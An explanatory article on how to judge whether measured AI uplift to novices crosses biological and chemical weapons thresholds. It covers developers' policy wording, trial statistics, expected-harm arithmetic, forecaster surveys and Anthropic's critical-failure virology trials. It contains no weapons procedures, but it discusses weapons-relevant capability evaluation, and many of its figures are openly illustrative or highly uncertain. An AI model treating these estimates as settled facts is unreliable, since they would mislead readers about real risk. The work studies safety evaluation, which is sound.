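# How much measured uplift to novices should count as crossing a weapons threshold

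## What novice uplift trials measure and what the written thresholds leave open

A novice uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves novices' performance on a task relevant to making biological or chemical weapons. This improvement is called uplift. Novices here are people with at most basic technical training and little or no hands-on experience of the task. When OpenAI warned in 2025 that its next models would probably reach its high-risk class for biology, Fortune (2025) explained the company's phrase "novice uplift" as allowing people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons.

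The trials matter because AI developers have promised new protections for models that reach a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that such thresholds are a common element. For biological and chemical weapons, the threshold that a developer is likely to reach first concerns novices. Few people have the expertise to build such a weapon, and a model that gave the same ability to people with an ordinary science education would greatly enlarge that group.

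A trial measures novices' gain as a number, but the policies contain no number to compare it with, so somebody has to decide how large a gain crosses the threshold.

### Two groups, one task

In the simplest trial, the organisers recruit novices, randomly assign them to two groups, and give everyone the same task and time limit. The control group may use the internet, while the other group may use both the internet and the model. Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in talent and effort, so a difference in scores too large to attribute to chance is evidence that the model caused it.

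Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run trials of this kind. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes a 2024 trial on basic biology procedures, which found no evidence that Claude improved performance. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical weapons project, using either the internet alone or a Claude model without its usual protections. Those with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer of the errors that the expert graders considered important. A written plan does not test whether someone has the practical skill, materials and persistence that, as Último Segundo notes, a real attempt would also require.

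Organisers remove the protections because the trial is meant to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards, so they have to know what it could do for a person who got past them. OpenAI follows the same reasoning. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that contains its thresholds, evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and they treat the ability they draw out as a lower bound.

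The risk from a model depends on what people do with it, which an exam score doesn't measure, although giving the model an exam is far cheaper than running a trial with novices. A model might answer nine in ten expert questions correctly and still produce no uplift, because novices could quickly find the same answers by searching, or because they don't know what to ask and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A model with a mediocre score might help a great deal if it is good at the point where beginners get stuck. Some people in any group will succeed without the model. The control group shows how many, and only success above that level counts as uplift.

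OpenAI's policy uses the word "counterfactual" for this comparison, and the company tracks a danger only if the harm is "net new", meaning out of reach with existing tools. Every covered model goes through automated tests, which the company describes as proxies for the real capability, but human trials are the exception. Laboratory studies are among the "deep dives" that an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, may request when it wants more evidence. Most decisions about novices therefore rest partly on tests that involve no novices.

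The meaning of the result also depends on the control group. OpenAI sets its baseline at the tools available in 2021. A control group recruited today has today's internet, where search engines answer questions with AI-written text, and may do better than people could have done in 2021. If so, the measured uplift would be smaller than the uplift over OpenAI's baseline. If the organisers give the control group last year's chatbot, they measure only how much more the new model helps than the old one, and a series of small increases could add up to a large one that no single trial recorded.

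### What the thresholds say, and the missing number

OpenAI calls its novice-level threshold for biological and chemical capability "High". A model reaches it when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". It describes the risk at this level as a "significantly increased" likelihood and frequency of attacks by non-state actors.

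OpenAI's policy does give figures for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it gives no figure for how much a model must contribute to that harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has the same gap. It counts as systemic the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, and it states that its tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk quantify capabilities against "uplift metrics". But the novice tier repeats the "High" wording, and the tier below it covers "minimal advantage" over public information or "minor uplift" to experts. The framework separates minor from meaningful uplift only with examples, such as accurate troubleshooting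 of the kind an expert could give, and sets no figure.

The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is unclear whether the threshold is about enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The answer also determines whether a trial can help at all, since a group of 50 novices would almost never include a single success if the true rate were 0.01%.

Anthropic's wording is similar. Until February 2026 its threshold was CBRN-3, the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain such weapons and deploy them (reproduced on the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* page). The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. That could include both a biology graduate whom many people would hesitate to call a novice and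 an engineer who has never worked in a biology laboratory. The two would probably perform very differently in a control group. Anthropic now calls the novice level CB-1, which covers known chemical and biological weapons and keeps the test of significant help to people with a basic technical background.

In the September 2025 version of the framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the first critical level for these weapons concerned uplift to actors with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size, so somebody could calculate it, but the framework did not specify how much additional harm is enough. It also classified people by their resources, whereas the other two companies classify them by training. A well-trained person with little money would therefore fall under Google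 DeepMind's definition but not under the other companies'.

These policies change often, so it matters which thresholds are still in force. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18, 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged a new model by the existing framework, so the April 2025 wording stands until a replacement appears. Anthropic's version history (Anthropic, 2026) records a complete rewrite in February 2026 and three smaller updates by the end of May, the last of which revised the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, but none for the novice level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The main change is a set of "tracked" levels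 below the critical ones, and according to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these apply when risks "become significant". This gives Google an earlier trigger, but "significant" is also open to interpretation.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged the difficulty in its post on the February rewrite, writing that capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In the same month, it wrote that showing a model had not reached its threshold for automated AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company has at times used numerical lines, 5× and 2.8×, to help interpret the results of one kind of trial, but it never made them part of the weapons threshold.

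One argument against a fixed number is that trials differ in task, length and participants, so a doubling on a two-day writing exercise may mean much less than a doubling in a laboratory. A fixed number would also suggest more precision than the trials support, and might encourage companies to choose the trial design most likely to stay under it. OpenAI takes roughly this position, basing its decision on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound each test was. But outsiders cannot check such a decision, and the company commits to nothing before the results arrive. A team that sees a gain of 10 points can decide afterwards that 10 points is not significant. Setting a number for each trial in advance, with reasons, would answer most of the objection about differing designs and still leave room to weigh other evidence.

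A cautious approach also requires a number. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it. This sensibly shifts the burden of proof, but an evaluator cannot rule out meaningful assistance without knowing how much assistance is meaningful.

### The measures, on one invented trial

Suppose 100 novices attempt a task, 50 with the model and 50 in a control group without it. Before the trial starts, the organisers fix the endpoint, which is the outcome they will use to judge the trial. Here it is whether a participant completes the task. In the control group 5 people succeed (10%), and in the model group 10 succeed (20%). The size of this uplift can be stated in three ways.

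| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative uplift (risk ratio) | 20% ÷ 10% | 2 | 0.74 to 5.4 |
| Absolute uplift | 20% − 10% | 10 percentage points | −4 to 24 points |
| Odds ratio | (10 ÷ 40) ÷ (5 ÷ 45) | 2.25 | 0.71 to 7.1 |

Relative uplift, or the risk ratio, is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. Absolute uplift is the rate with the model minus the rate without it. If the endpoint is a score, both can be calculated from average scores instead. The odds ratio is less intuitive. Odds are successes divided by failures, here 10/40 with the model and 5/45 without, and the odds ratio is the first divided by the second. When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, and here they are 2.25 and 2. The gap is larger when success is common. If the success rates were 80% with the model and 50% without, the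 odds ratio would be 4 but the risk ratio only 1.6, so reading the odds ratio as "four times as likely to succeed" would greatly overstate the result.

A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. If many teams repeated the trial and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The intervals in this example are wide enough that the model could slightly hinder novices or multiply their success rate by more than five, and an honest report of the trial should include both possibilities.

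A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. For the invented trial, the usual approximate test gives about 0.16, and Fisher's exact test, a more conservative method often preferred for small counts, gives 0.26. By convention, a result is statistically significant if the p-value falls below a preset limit, usually 0.05, so the trial found no significant uplift. Readers can easily mistake this for a finding that the model is harmless.

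How easily a trial can miss a real effect depends on its statistical power, the probability that it yields a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Suppose the model raises the success rate from 10% to 20%. A trial with 50 people in each group would have less than a 30% chance of reaching significance, so it would usually miss the doubling.

Bayesian analysts start from an explicit assumption about what is plausible and update it with the data. Instead of a confidence interval, they report a credible interval, which contains the true value with a stated probability, given that starting assumption. They can also calculate the probability that the model raises novices' chances of success, which is about 91% in the invented trial if they start by treating every success rate as equally likely. The same 15 successes among 100 people can therefore be reported as "not significant"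 or as "91% likely to help", and a decision-maker who hears only one of these will probably be swayed by it.

In the final decision, a false negative means judging that the model hasn't crossed the threshold when it has, which leaves a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A false positive is the reverse error, and it burdens legitimate users unnecessarily. To guard against false negatives, a decision-maker can set a tolerated uplift, the largest gain they would accept without stronger safeguards, and apply a rule-out test in which the model passes only if the upper end of the interval is below that limit. With a tolerated uplift of 15 points, the invented model fails because its interval reaches 24.

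### Five possible answers

One possible rule is that a model crosses the threshold when its measured uplift is statistically significant, with a p-value below 5%. This rule is familiar and hard to bend after the fact, but the result depends on the size of the trial as well as on how much the model helps. The invented trial would not count as a crossing, but the same success rates with 500 people in each group easily would.

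Another option is to set a minimum effect size and compare the best estimate with it, whatever the p-value. This puts the focus back on the size of the danger, but in small trials a few results can change the decision. Three more successes in the control group would have cut the gain in the invented example from 10 points to 4.

A threshold for effect size must specify whether the gain is relative or absolute. If the threshold were a doubling of the success rate, the invented model would cross it, but so would a model that raised novices' success rate from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. If it were a gain of 10 percentage points, only the first model would cross it, which may be a mistake if a very large number of people have access to the second.

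The remaining candidate has graders count critical failures. Weapons work, like most laboratory work, has critical steps, and failing any one of them ruins the whole attempt. A participant can earn 90% of the marks and still fail a critical step, while another with a lower score can get them all right. On this view, the decision-maker should give much more weight to how far the model reduces critical failures than to the average mark.

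## Working back from an acceptable risk to an acceptable uplift

A trial can show that a model doubles novices' success rate on a task, but not whether a doubling is too much. That depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how many people a successful attack would kill. It also depends on how much additional danger the decision-maker is prepared to accept, which no experiment can determine.

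*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends deciding on the acceptable risk first. It distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. One example of a risk threshold is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A developer would choose those two figures and then work out which capability would raise the likelihood to that limit. The policies on biological and chemical weapons mostly don't set an acceptable risk first.

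### The expected-harm model

The simplest model of the risk has three factors:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Expected harm is an average over possible futures, so a one in a thousand chance this year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people counts as 10 expected deaths, even though the actual toll will almost certainly be zero.

Uplift affects the second factor, the probability of success, and a trial is meant to measure part of that effect. A helpful model may also increase the number of attempts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, points out that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. News coverage could also give people the idea. But most people who plan mass violence have easier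 methods, and Righetti notes that COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to ISIS or al-Qaeda.

A model could also raise the third factor, the harm per success, by helping someone make a worse weapon. The novice thresholds concern known weapons, so it is reasonable to hold that factor constant here.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten attempts per decade with or without the model, and each success kills 10,000 people. The table shows what happens if the model doubles a very low success rate or a much higher one.

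| Success rate without the model | Success rate with the model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Added expected deaths per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 2 | 0.01 points | 10 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points | 5,000 |

The relative uplift is the same in both rows, but the second doubling adds 500 times as many expected deaths. The formula uses the difference between the two success rates, so Koessler and colleagues argue for measuring increases in risk in absolute terms.

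The gap grows if the model also attracts more attackers. If the second row had twenty attempts instead of ten, expected deaths would rise from 5,000 to 20,000 per decade. An analyst who assumed a constant number of attempts would predict an increase of 5,000 and miss the other 10,000.

### Solving for the tolerated uplift

As long as the number of attempts stays the same, the added harm is the number of attempts times the absolute uplift times the harm per success. Rearranging gives the largest uplift that keeps the added harm within the allowance:

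tolerated uplift = tolerated added harm ÷ (number of attempts × harm per success)

If the decision-maker accepts 100 additional expected deaths per decade, the tolerated uplift in the invented example is 100 ÷ (10 × 10,000), or 0.1 percentage points. Within that limit, the model could raise a success rate of 0.01% elevenfold, to 0.11%, but could raise a rate of 5% only to 5.1%.

Two corrections can change this answer a great deal. The first is for additional attempts, which count against the allowance even if the model makes nobody more competent. One additional attempt per decade adds 500 expected deaths if the success rate is 5%, which is five times the allowance and leaves no room for uplift, but only one expected death if the success rate is 0.01%.

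The second correction is necessary because a trial usually covers only one stage of an attack. If only one in ten people who managed the laboratory stage would also manage everything else, a gain of 1 point in the laboratory would produce a gain of 0.1 points in successful attacks. The tolerated uplift in the trial would then be ten times higher, at 1 point. This adjustment works only if the model gives no help with the other stages. If it also helps with planning, more of the people who finish the laboratory stage will succeed, and the tolerated uplift falls again.

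*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, says that information alone may not get an attacker past the practical obstacles. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, would therefore use the novice threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

Real attackers may also give up sooner than trial participants. Righetti estimates that of the people who would put a month of effort into such a project, about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. A model that helps only the most persistent would therefore barely raise the overall success rate. A trial that keeps participants working for months may overstate the gain among people who would have dropped out.

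### What forecasters have put into the formula

Anthropic has not published its threat analysis, and most of the estimates that outsiders can inspect come from independent researchers. The most detailed is Righetti's, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation. It covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are caused by individuals or groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

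Righetti splits the three factors into six. The number of attempts becomes the number of people with the relevant education and money, times the share who would try in a given year. The probability of success becomes the chance of succeeding at the laboratory work, times the chance of overcoming the other practical obstacles without being caught, times the chance that a release grows into an epidemic. The sixth factor is the number of deaths. He based his estimates on case studies, interviews, a survey of forecasters and comparable events such as assassination attempts.

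In his main scenario, a randomised trial finds that, with a model's help, the share of science graduates who complete a demanding laboratory task within three months rises by 10 percentage points. The model also helps people write attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. Without further safeguards, the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% credible interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with an interval of 1,200 to 305,000 for the second figure.

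Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and from 2,000 to 8,000 expected deaths.

Righetti concludes that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because 12,000 additional deaths a year are equivalent to roughly $100 billion. This comparison is slightly imprecise, because OpenAI's definition describes how bad the harm is if it happens, whereas Righetti's figure is an average over many years, most of which have no epidemic. A single epidemic of the kind he models would count as severe however unlikely it was. The calculation is more useful for deciding how much more likely a model can be allowed to make such harm, which OpenAI's policy does not specify.

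On his central values, one percentage point of uplift would add about 900 expected deaths a year. He counts about 20 million science graduates worldwide with enough money to try. If another 1% of them could do the laboratory work, that would be 200,000 more people, and about three in ten of those, or 60,000, would also get past the remaining obstacles. At his rate of 0.03 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.0018 attempts a year. One attempt in five would lead to an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise by about 0.036 percentage points. Multiplying that by 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives the 900 deaths, although multiplying central values in this way gives somewhat higher tolls than his full simulation.

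On these numbers, a decision-maker who would accept one additional epidemic per thousand years, or 0.1 percentage points of added annual risk, could tolerate an uplift of just under 3 points. An uplift of 10 points would add 0.36 percentage points to the annual risk, less than half of the increase in Righetti's scenario. The rest comes from his assumptions that the model also helps people with more or less training and that people without doctorates try twice as often.

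Another way to link capability to risk is to ask people to estimate the risk directly instead of calculating it from its parts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute, which summarizes the results in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus.

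The order of those last two figures is odd. A test score should be alarming mainly because it suggests that people could succeed in a laboratory, yet the experts' median risk estimate was higher for the test score than for laboratory success by half of all non-experts. The experts may have taken the score as a sign of wider ability, including the ability to help trained scientists. Or they may have answered each question without comparing their answers, which would be a reason not to rely on differences this small.

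A later survey asked directly about trial results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters before and after a laboratory trial of 153 novices that found no significant uplift. They asked the forecasters to suppose that in a repeat of the trial, 25% of novices succeeded with the model and 5% without it. The median estimate of the annual risk of an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with the model, the estimate rose to 1.3%.

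| Estimate | What counts as the event | Assumed capability | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic above 10,000 deaths, caused by a lone actor or very small group | 10 points more science graduates succeed in the laboratory, plus help with planning | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Median of Righetti's reviewers | Same | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic above 100,000 deaths | Half of non-experts can make a known virus | 0.3% | 1.25% |
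| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 25% of novices succeed in the trial with the model, 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |

In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a fivefold relative uplift only roughly doubled the risk. One reason is that their definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which novice uplift would do little to change. In percentage points, the relation is roughly linear, with each point of absolute uplift adding about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk. The same tolerance of one additional epidemic per thousand years would therefore allow an uplift of about 5 points, compared with just under 3 using Righetti's central values.

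The two answers are closer than one might expect from such different methods, but they are not independent. Righetti co-wrote the 2025 survey and used it in his model, and Williams worked on both surveys. The two answers also concern events that differ in size and cause. Their agreement is good evidence that a small group of researchers has a consistent view, but much weaker evidence that the view is correct.

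The respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial result and each other's forecasts. They probably learned from what they saw, but some may also have moved because they didn't want to stand out.

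### Are the inputs too uncertain to use?

These inputs are so uncertain that the result may be meaningless, and the number of attempts is the most uncertain of them. For science graduates, Righetti gives an interval of 0.003 to 0.3 attempts per million people a year. With his central values for everything else, the uplift that adds one epidemic per thousand years could be anywhere from 0.3 to 28 points. Most trials could not detect a gain of 0.3 points, while a threshold of 28 points would let a model enable a quarter of all science graduates to do the laboratory work without crossing it.

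Experience will not narrow this range soon. Aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have records of very many flights and can test components until they fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI insights from the AI Action Summit*, a summary of expert discussions published by the OECD, warns against applying this analogy to AI. Nobody has a comparable record of attempted epidemics. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, the average wait for a single event would be more than 300 years, so forecasters will not learn in time whether 0.3% was a more accurate estimate than 0.1%.

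Forecasts that could be checked were often wrong, in both directions. Most participants in the 2025 survey did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. But forecasters overestimated how well novices with AI models would do in the laboratory. The median forecaster predicted that 27% would complete the trial's three core tasks, while Parry and colleagues report that only 5.2% did, and virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts.

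Experts in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warned that companies may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below their own thresholds. A formula with several unobservable inputs makes this easy, since halving three of them reduces the result to an eighth. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review of the evidence, recommends more precise threat models and better experiments before anyone relies on assessments or makes them mandatory.

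In a brief on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum says the drawback of risk thresholds is that future risks are difficult to estimate. Capability thresholds are easier to measure and have become the most common kind. But the Forum acknowledges that developers still have to judge what counts as "significant" uplift, so the difficult question is now how to define that word.

Koessler and colleagues reply that a developer accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes the level down. If a developer measures a gain of 10 points in the laboratory and decides that this is not significant, then on Righetti's central values it has accepted about 9,000 additional expected deaths a year before safeguards, counting only attempts by science graduates. If the developer finds that figure absurd, it must believe that far fewer people would try, that more of them would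 fail at later stages, or that an epidemic would kill fewer people. Each of those beliefs is an input to the formula, and leaving out the calculation makes it harder for others to see which one the decision depends on.

This reply correctly shows that any threshold depends on the inputs, but it doesn't improve the estimates, and a tolerated uplift of "2.8 points" would suggest a precision that nobody has. A decision-maker should publish the range and the assumptions behind each end. Which part of the range to act on depends on how much worse a false negative is than a false positive.

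Safeguards affect that choice. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make a known virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A low threshold is easier to defend if crossing it leads to protections that remove most of the added risk at a modest cost. However, part of the reduction in that scenario depends on legislation, which a developer can't bring about alone.

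Larger trials can narrow the estimate of how many novices succeed in a laboratory, but not the estimate of how many people would want to try, which is the input with the hundredfold range. Righetti suggests that government agencies, which may know of plots that never became public, are better placed to reduce this uncertainty. Until they do, two developers with identical trial results could defensibly set tolerated uplifts of 1 point and 10 points.

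## Choosing what to score: the whole task, an average mark or the critical steps

After settling on a tolerated uplift, a decision-maker must also decide which outcome it applies to. The natural endpoint is completion of the whole workflow, because the formula for expected harm uses the probability that a whole attempt succeeds. This endpoint is also easy to interpret, since a gain of 5 percentage points means that five more people in every hundred can do the work. Graders also don't have to agree on partial credit.

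Scoring the whole task is difficult because novices rarely complete anything this hard. In the laboratory trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of model users completed the core tasks. That was about four people, so one more or one fewer would change the result noticeably. Scoring by completion also gives the same zero to a participant who failed at the last step and to one who never started. If a model got most novices as far as the last step, the completion rate might not change at all, and evaluators would not learn how close the novices had come.

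With an average rubric score, participants earn marks for each part of the work, so even those who fail add information, and a small trial can detect a smaller change. But a high average can hide a fatal error, and an average can fall when nothing important has changed. On one automated virology test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while the earlier Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small sub-steps that earned marks, and did not regard it as a real loss of ability.

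Graders can instead record only whether each participant gets the critical steps right. This gives several results per person, each for a step that would decide whether a real attempt succeeded. However, whoever writes the rubric has to know which steps are critical. If it omits a step that experts do by habit and never write down, a participant can pass everything on the list and still fail in practice. If it treats an error as fatal when a practitioner could easily fix it, the model will look less dangerous than it is. Experts don't fully agree on which steps are critical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the company's tests of that model, reports that most of the experts surveyed considered hands-on skill important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated.

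### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attempt has five steps and fails if any step fails. A novice with ordinary internet access passes each step half the time, so the chance of passing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If a model raises the pass rate on four steps to 90% and leaves the fifth unchanged, the chance of passing all five rises to 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or 32.8%.

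If the fifth step were much harder, so that novices passed it only 2% of the time with or without the model, the same help with the other four steps would raise their chance of completing all five from 0.13% to 1.3%.

| Fifth step | Model | Pass rate on the other four steps | Average pass rate over five steps | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Without | 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
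| 50% | With | 90% | 82% | 32.8% |
| 2% | Without | 50% | 40.4% | 0.13% |
| 2% | With | 90% | 72.4% | 1.3% |

The relative uplift is 10.5 in both cases, because the fifth step appears in both success rates and cancels out in the division. The absolute uplift is 29.7 points with the easier fifth step but only 1.2 points with the harder one. A hard step that the model can't help with therefore limits the danger from its help with the other steps. With the harder fifth step, even novices who always succeeded at the other four would complete the whole task only 2% of the time.

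The average pass rate rises by 32 points in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the bottleneck. It can also rank a less dangerous model above a more dangerous one. A different model might not help with the four ordinary steps but raise the pass rate on the hard one from 2% to 50%. The average would rise by less than 10 points, yet the chance of completing the chain would rise 25-fold, to 3.1%.

Counting completions wouldn't reliably help either. In a trial with 50 people in each group and the hard fifth step, there is roughly an even chance that nobody in either group would finish, even though the model made success ten times as likely. Pass rates at each step would clearly show the improvement, as well as the more important finding that performance on the fifth step had not improved.

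Multiplying the pass rates assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that people who pass one step are no more likely than others to pass the next. But careful and talented people tend to do better at everything. Suppose half of the novices pass each step 80% of the time and the other half 20%. The average at each step is still 50%, but 16.4% of the novices complete all five steps, about five times the 3.1% predicted by multiplying the averages. An evaluator should therefore follow individuals through the chain where possible instead of multiplying group averages. This is awkward in a laboratory, because people who fail early never reach the later steps unless the organisers give them a fresh start.

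The calculation also assumes each person tries only once. If each person tries the whole chain ten times, and luck alone decides each attempt, the success rates with the hard fifth step rise to about 1.2% without the model and 12% with it, but the relative uplift barely changes.

The result changes greatly if people can see that a step has failed and repeat just that step. With up to five tries at each, a person passes a 50% step 97% of the time and a 2% step 9.6% of the time. The chain then succeeds 8.5% of the time without the model and 9.6% with it. Both groups are far more likely to succeed than before, but the model's relative uplift falls from 10.5 to about 1.1, because repeating the four ordinary steps provides most of the benefit that the model did. A model that only raised the hard step from 2% to 10% per try would increase the same people's chance of success from 8.5% to 36%.

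These figures somewhat overstate how much retrying helps. They are calculated as if each attempt were independent, but a novice who has misunderstood a step will often repeat the mistake.

### Anthropic's virology protocol trials

Anthropic has used critical failures as a formal endpoint in a series of trials in which biologists write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure, though nobody carries out the protocols. The rubric has 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates", each covering an error that would by itself make the whole procedure fail. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric. It also graded Anthropic's two-day planning trial, which had only 8 to 10 people per group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a nonprofit's comparison of AI companies.

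The participants have doctorates in biology or equivalent training, so they are not novices, although Anthropic notes that those in the Mythos Preview trial had no background in weapons or biodefence. For Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, the company used the trial to judge its CBRN-4 threshold, the level above the novice threshold, which concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes. For Mythos Preview, it listed the same trial under known biological weapons, the subject of the novice threshold, but still recruited PhD-level biologists. It is unclear whether the model would help novices more or less than biologists, since novices have more to learn but are worse at spotting the model's mistakes.

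One part of the Mythos Preview trial is more informative about novices. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself, with additional tools, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used the model. If the model alone does about as well as a biologist using it, a novice who asked for the protocol might get one of similar quality, but that wouldn't show that the novice could carry it out.

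Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic set two thresholds, and meeting either would have been an important signal of growing capability. One was an average score more than twice the control group's, and the other was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, 1.97 times the control group's score, and made an average of 5.8 critical failures. The model missed the first threshold so narrowly that, with ten people in the group, raising one participant's score by about 0.1 would have brought the ratio to 2.

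Anthropic described both thresholds as highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lowered the threshold for failures from 4.5 to 1.8, a tenth of the gates, after further analysis and expert advice. The company argued that the stricter figure better reflected the obstacles people would face in physically carrying out a complex protocol.

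If all 18 gates in the chain were equally difficult and independent, the average number of failures per protocol would determine the share of protocols with no failures.

| Trial group or threshold | Average critical failures out of 18 | Share of flawless protocols, if gates were equal and independent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 0.001% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.12% |
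| Original threshold | 4.5 | 0.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Threshold since February 2026 | 1.8 | 15% |

The real gates surely differ in difficulty, so the last column is only a rough guide. It suggests that the original threshold would have been reached when roughly one protocol in 180 was free of fatal errors, and that the current one is reached at about one in seven. Which threshold is more sensible depends on how many people given a protocol free of fatal errors could carry it out. If one in five could, a rise in the share of such protocols from almost none to 15% would add about 3 percentage points to real success, close to the uplift that Righetti's central values allow if one additional epidemic per thousand years is tolerable. If half could, the current threshold would be too lenient by that standard.

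Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 was low enough to cross the original threshold but not the revised one. Anthropic had revised the threshold one model earlier, with Opus 4.6, because it had changed its view of what the endpoint meant. The average for Opus 4.6 was well above both thresholds, so the revision did not turn a reported crossing into a pass.

### The order of the results

Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model at the time, yet people who used it averaged 6.6 critical failures, one more than those who used the earlier Opus 4.5. Their average score was 0.52, compared with 0.61 for the Opus 4.5 group. If the endpoint measured capability precisely, this would mean the newer model was worse at the task. That is possible, since Opus 4.6 also scored slightly lower on two automated virology tasks, but there are more ordinary explanations.

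Anthropic gave the Opus 4.6 group three days and the Opus 4.5 group four, although every participant had 16 hours of working time. The Opus 4 group had two days, so the longer schedule may explain part of the large improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. The groups were also small, with ten people each for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and twelve for Mythos Preview, so a few unusually good or careless biologists could noticeably shift an average. Scoring adds further uncertainty, because Anthropic first reported the Opus 4.5 result as 5.8 failures and a score of 0.668, then as 5.6 and 0.61 in the next system card.

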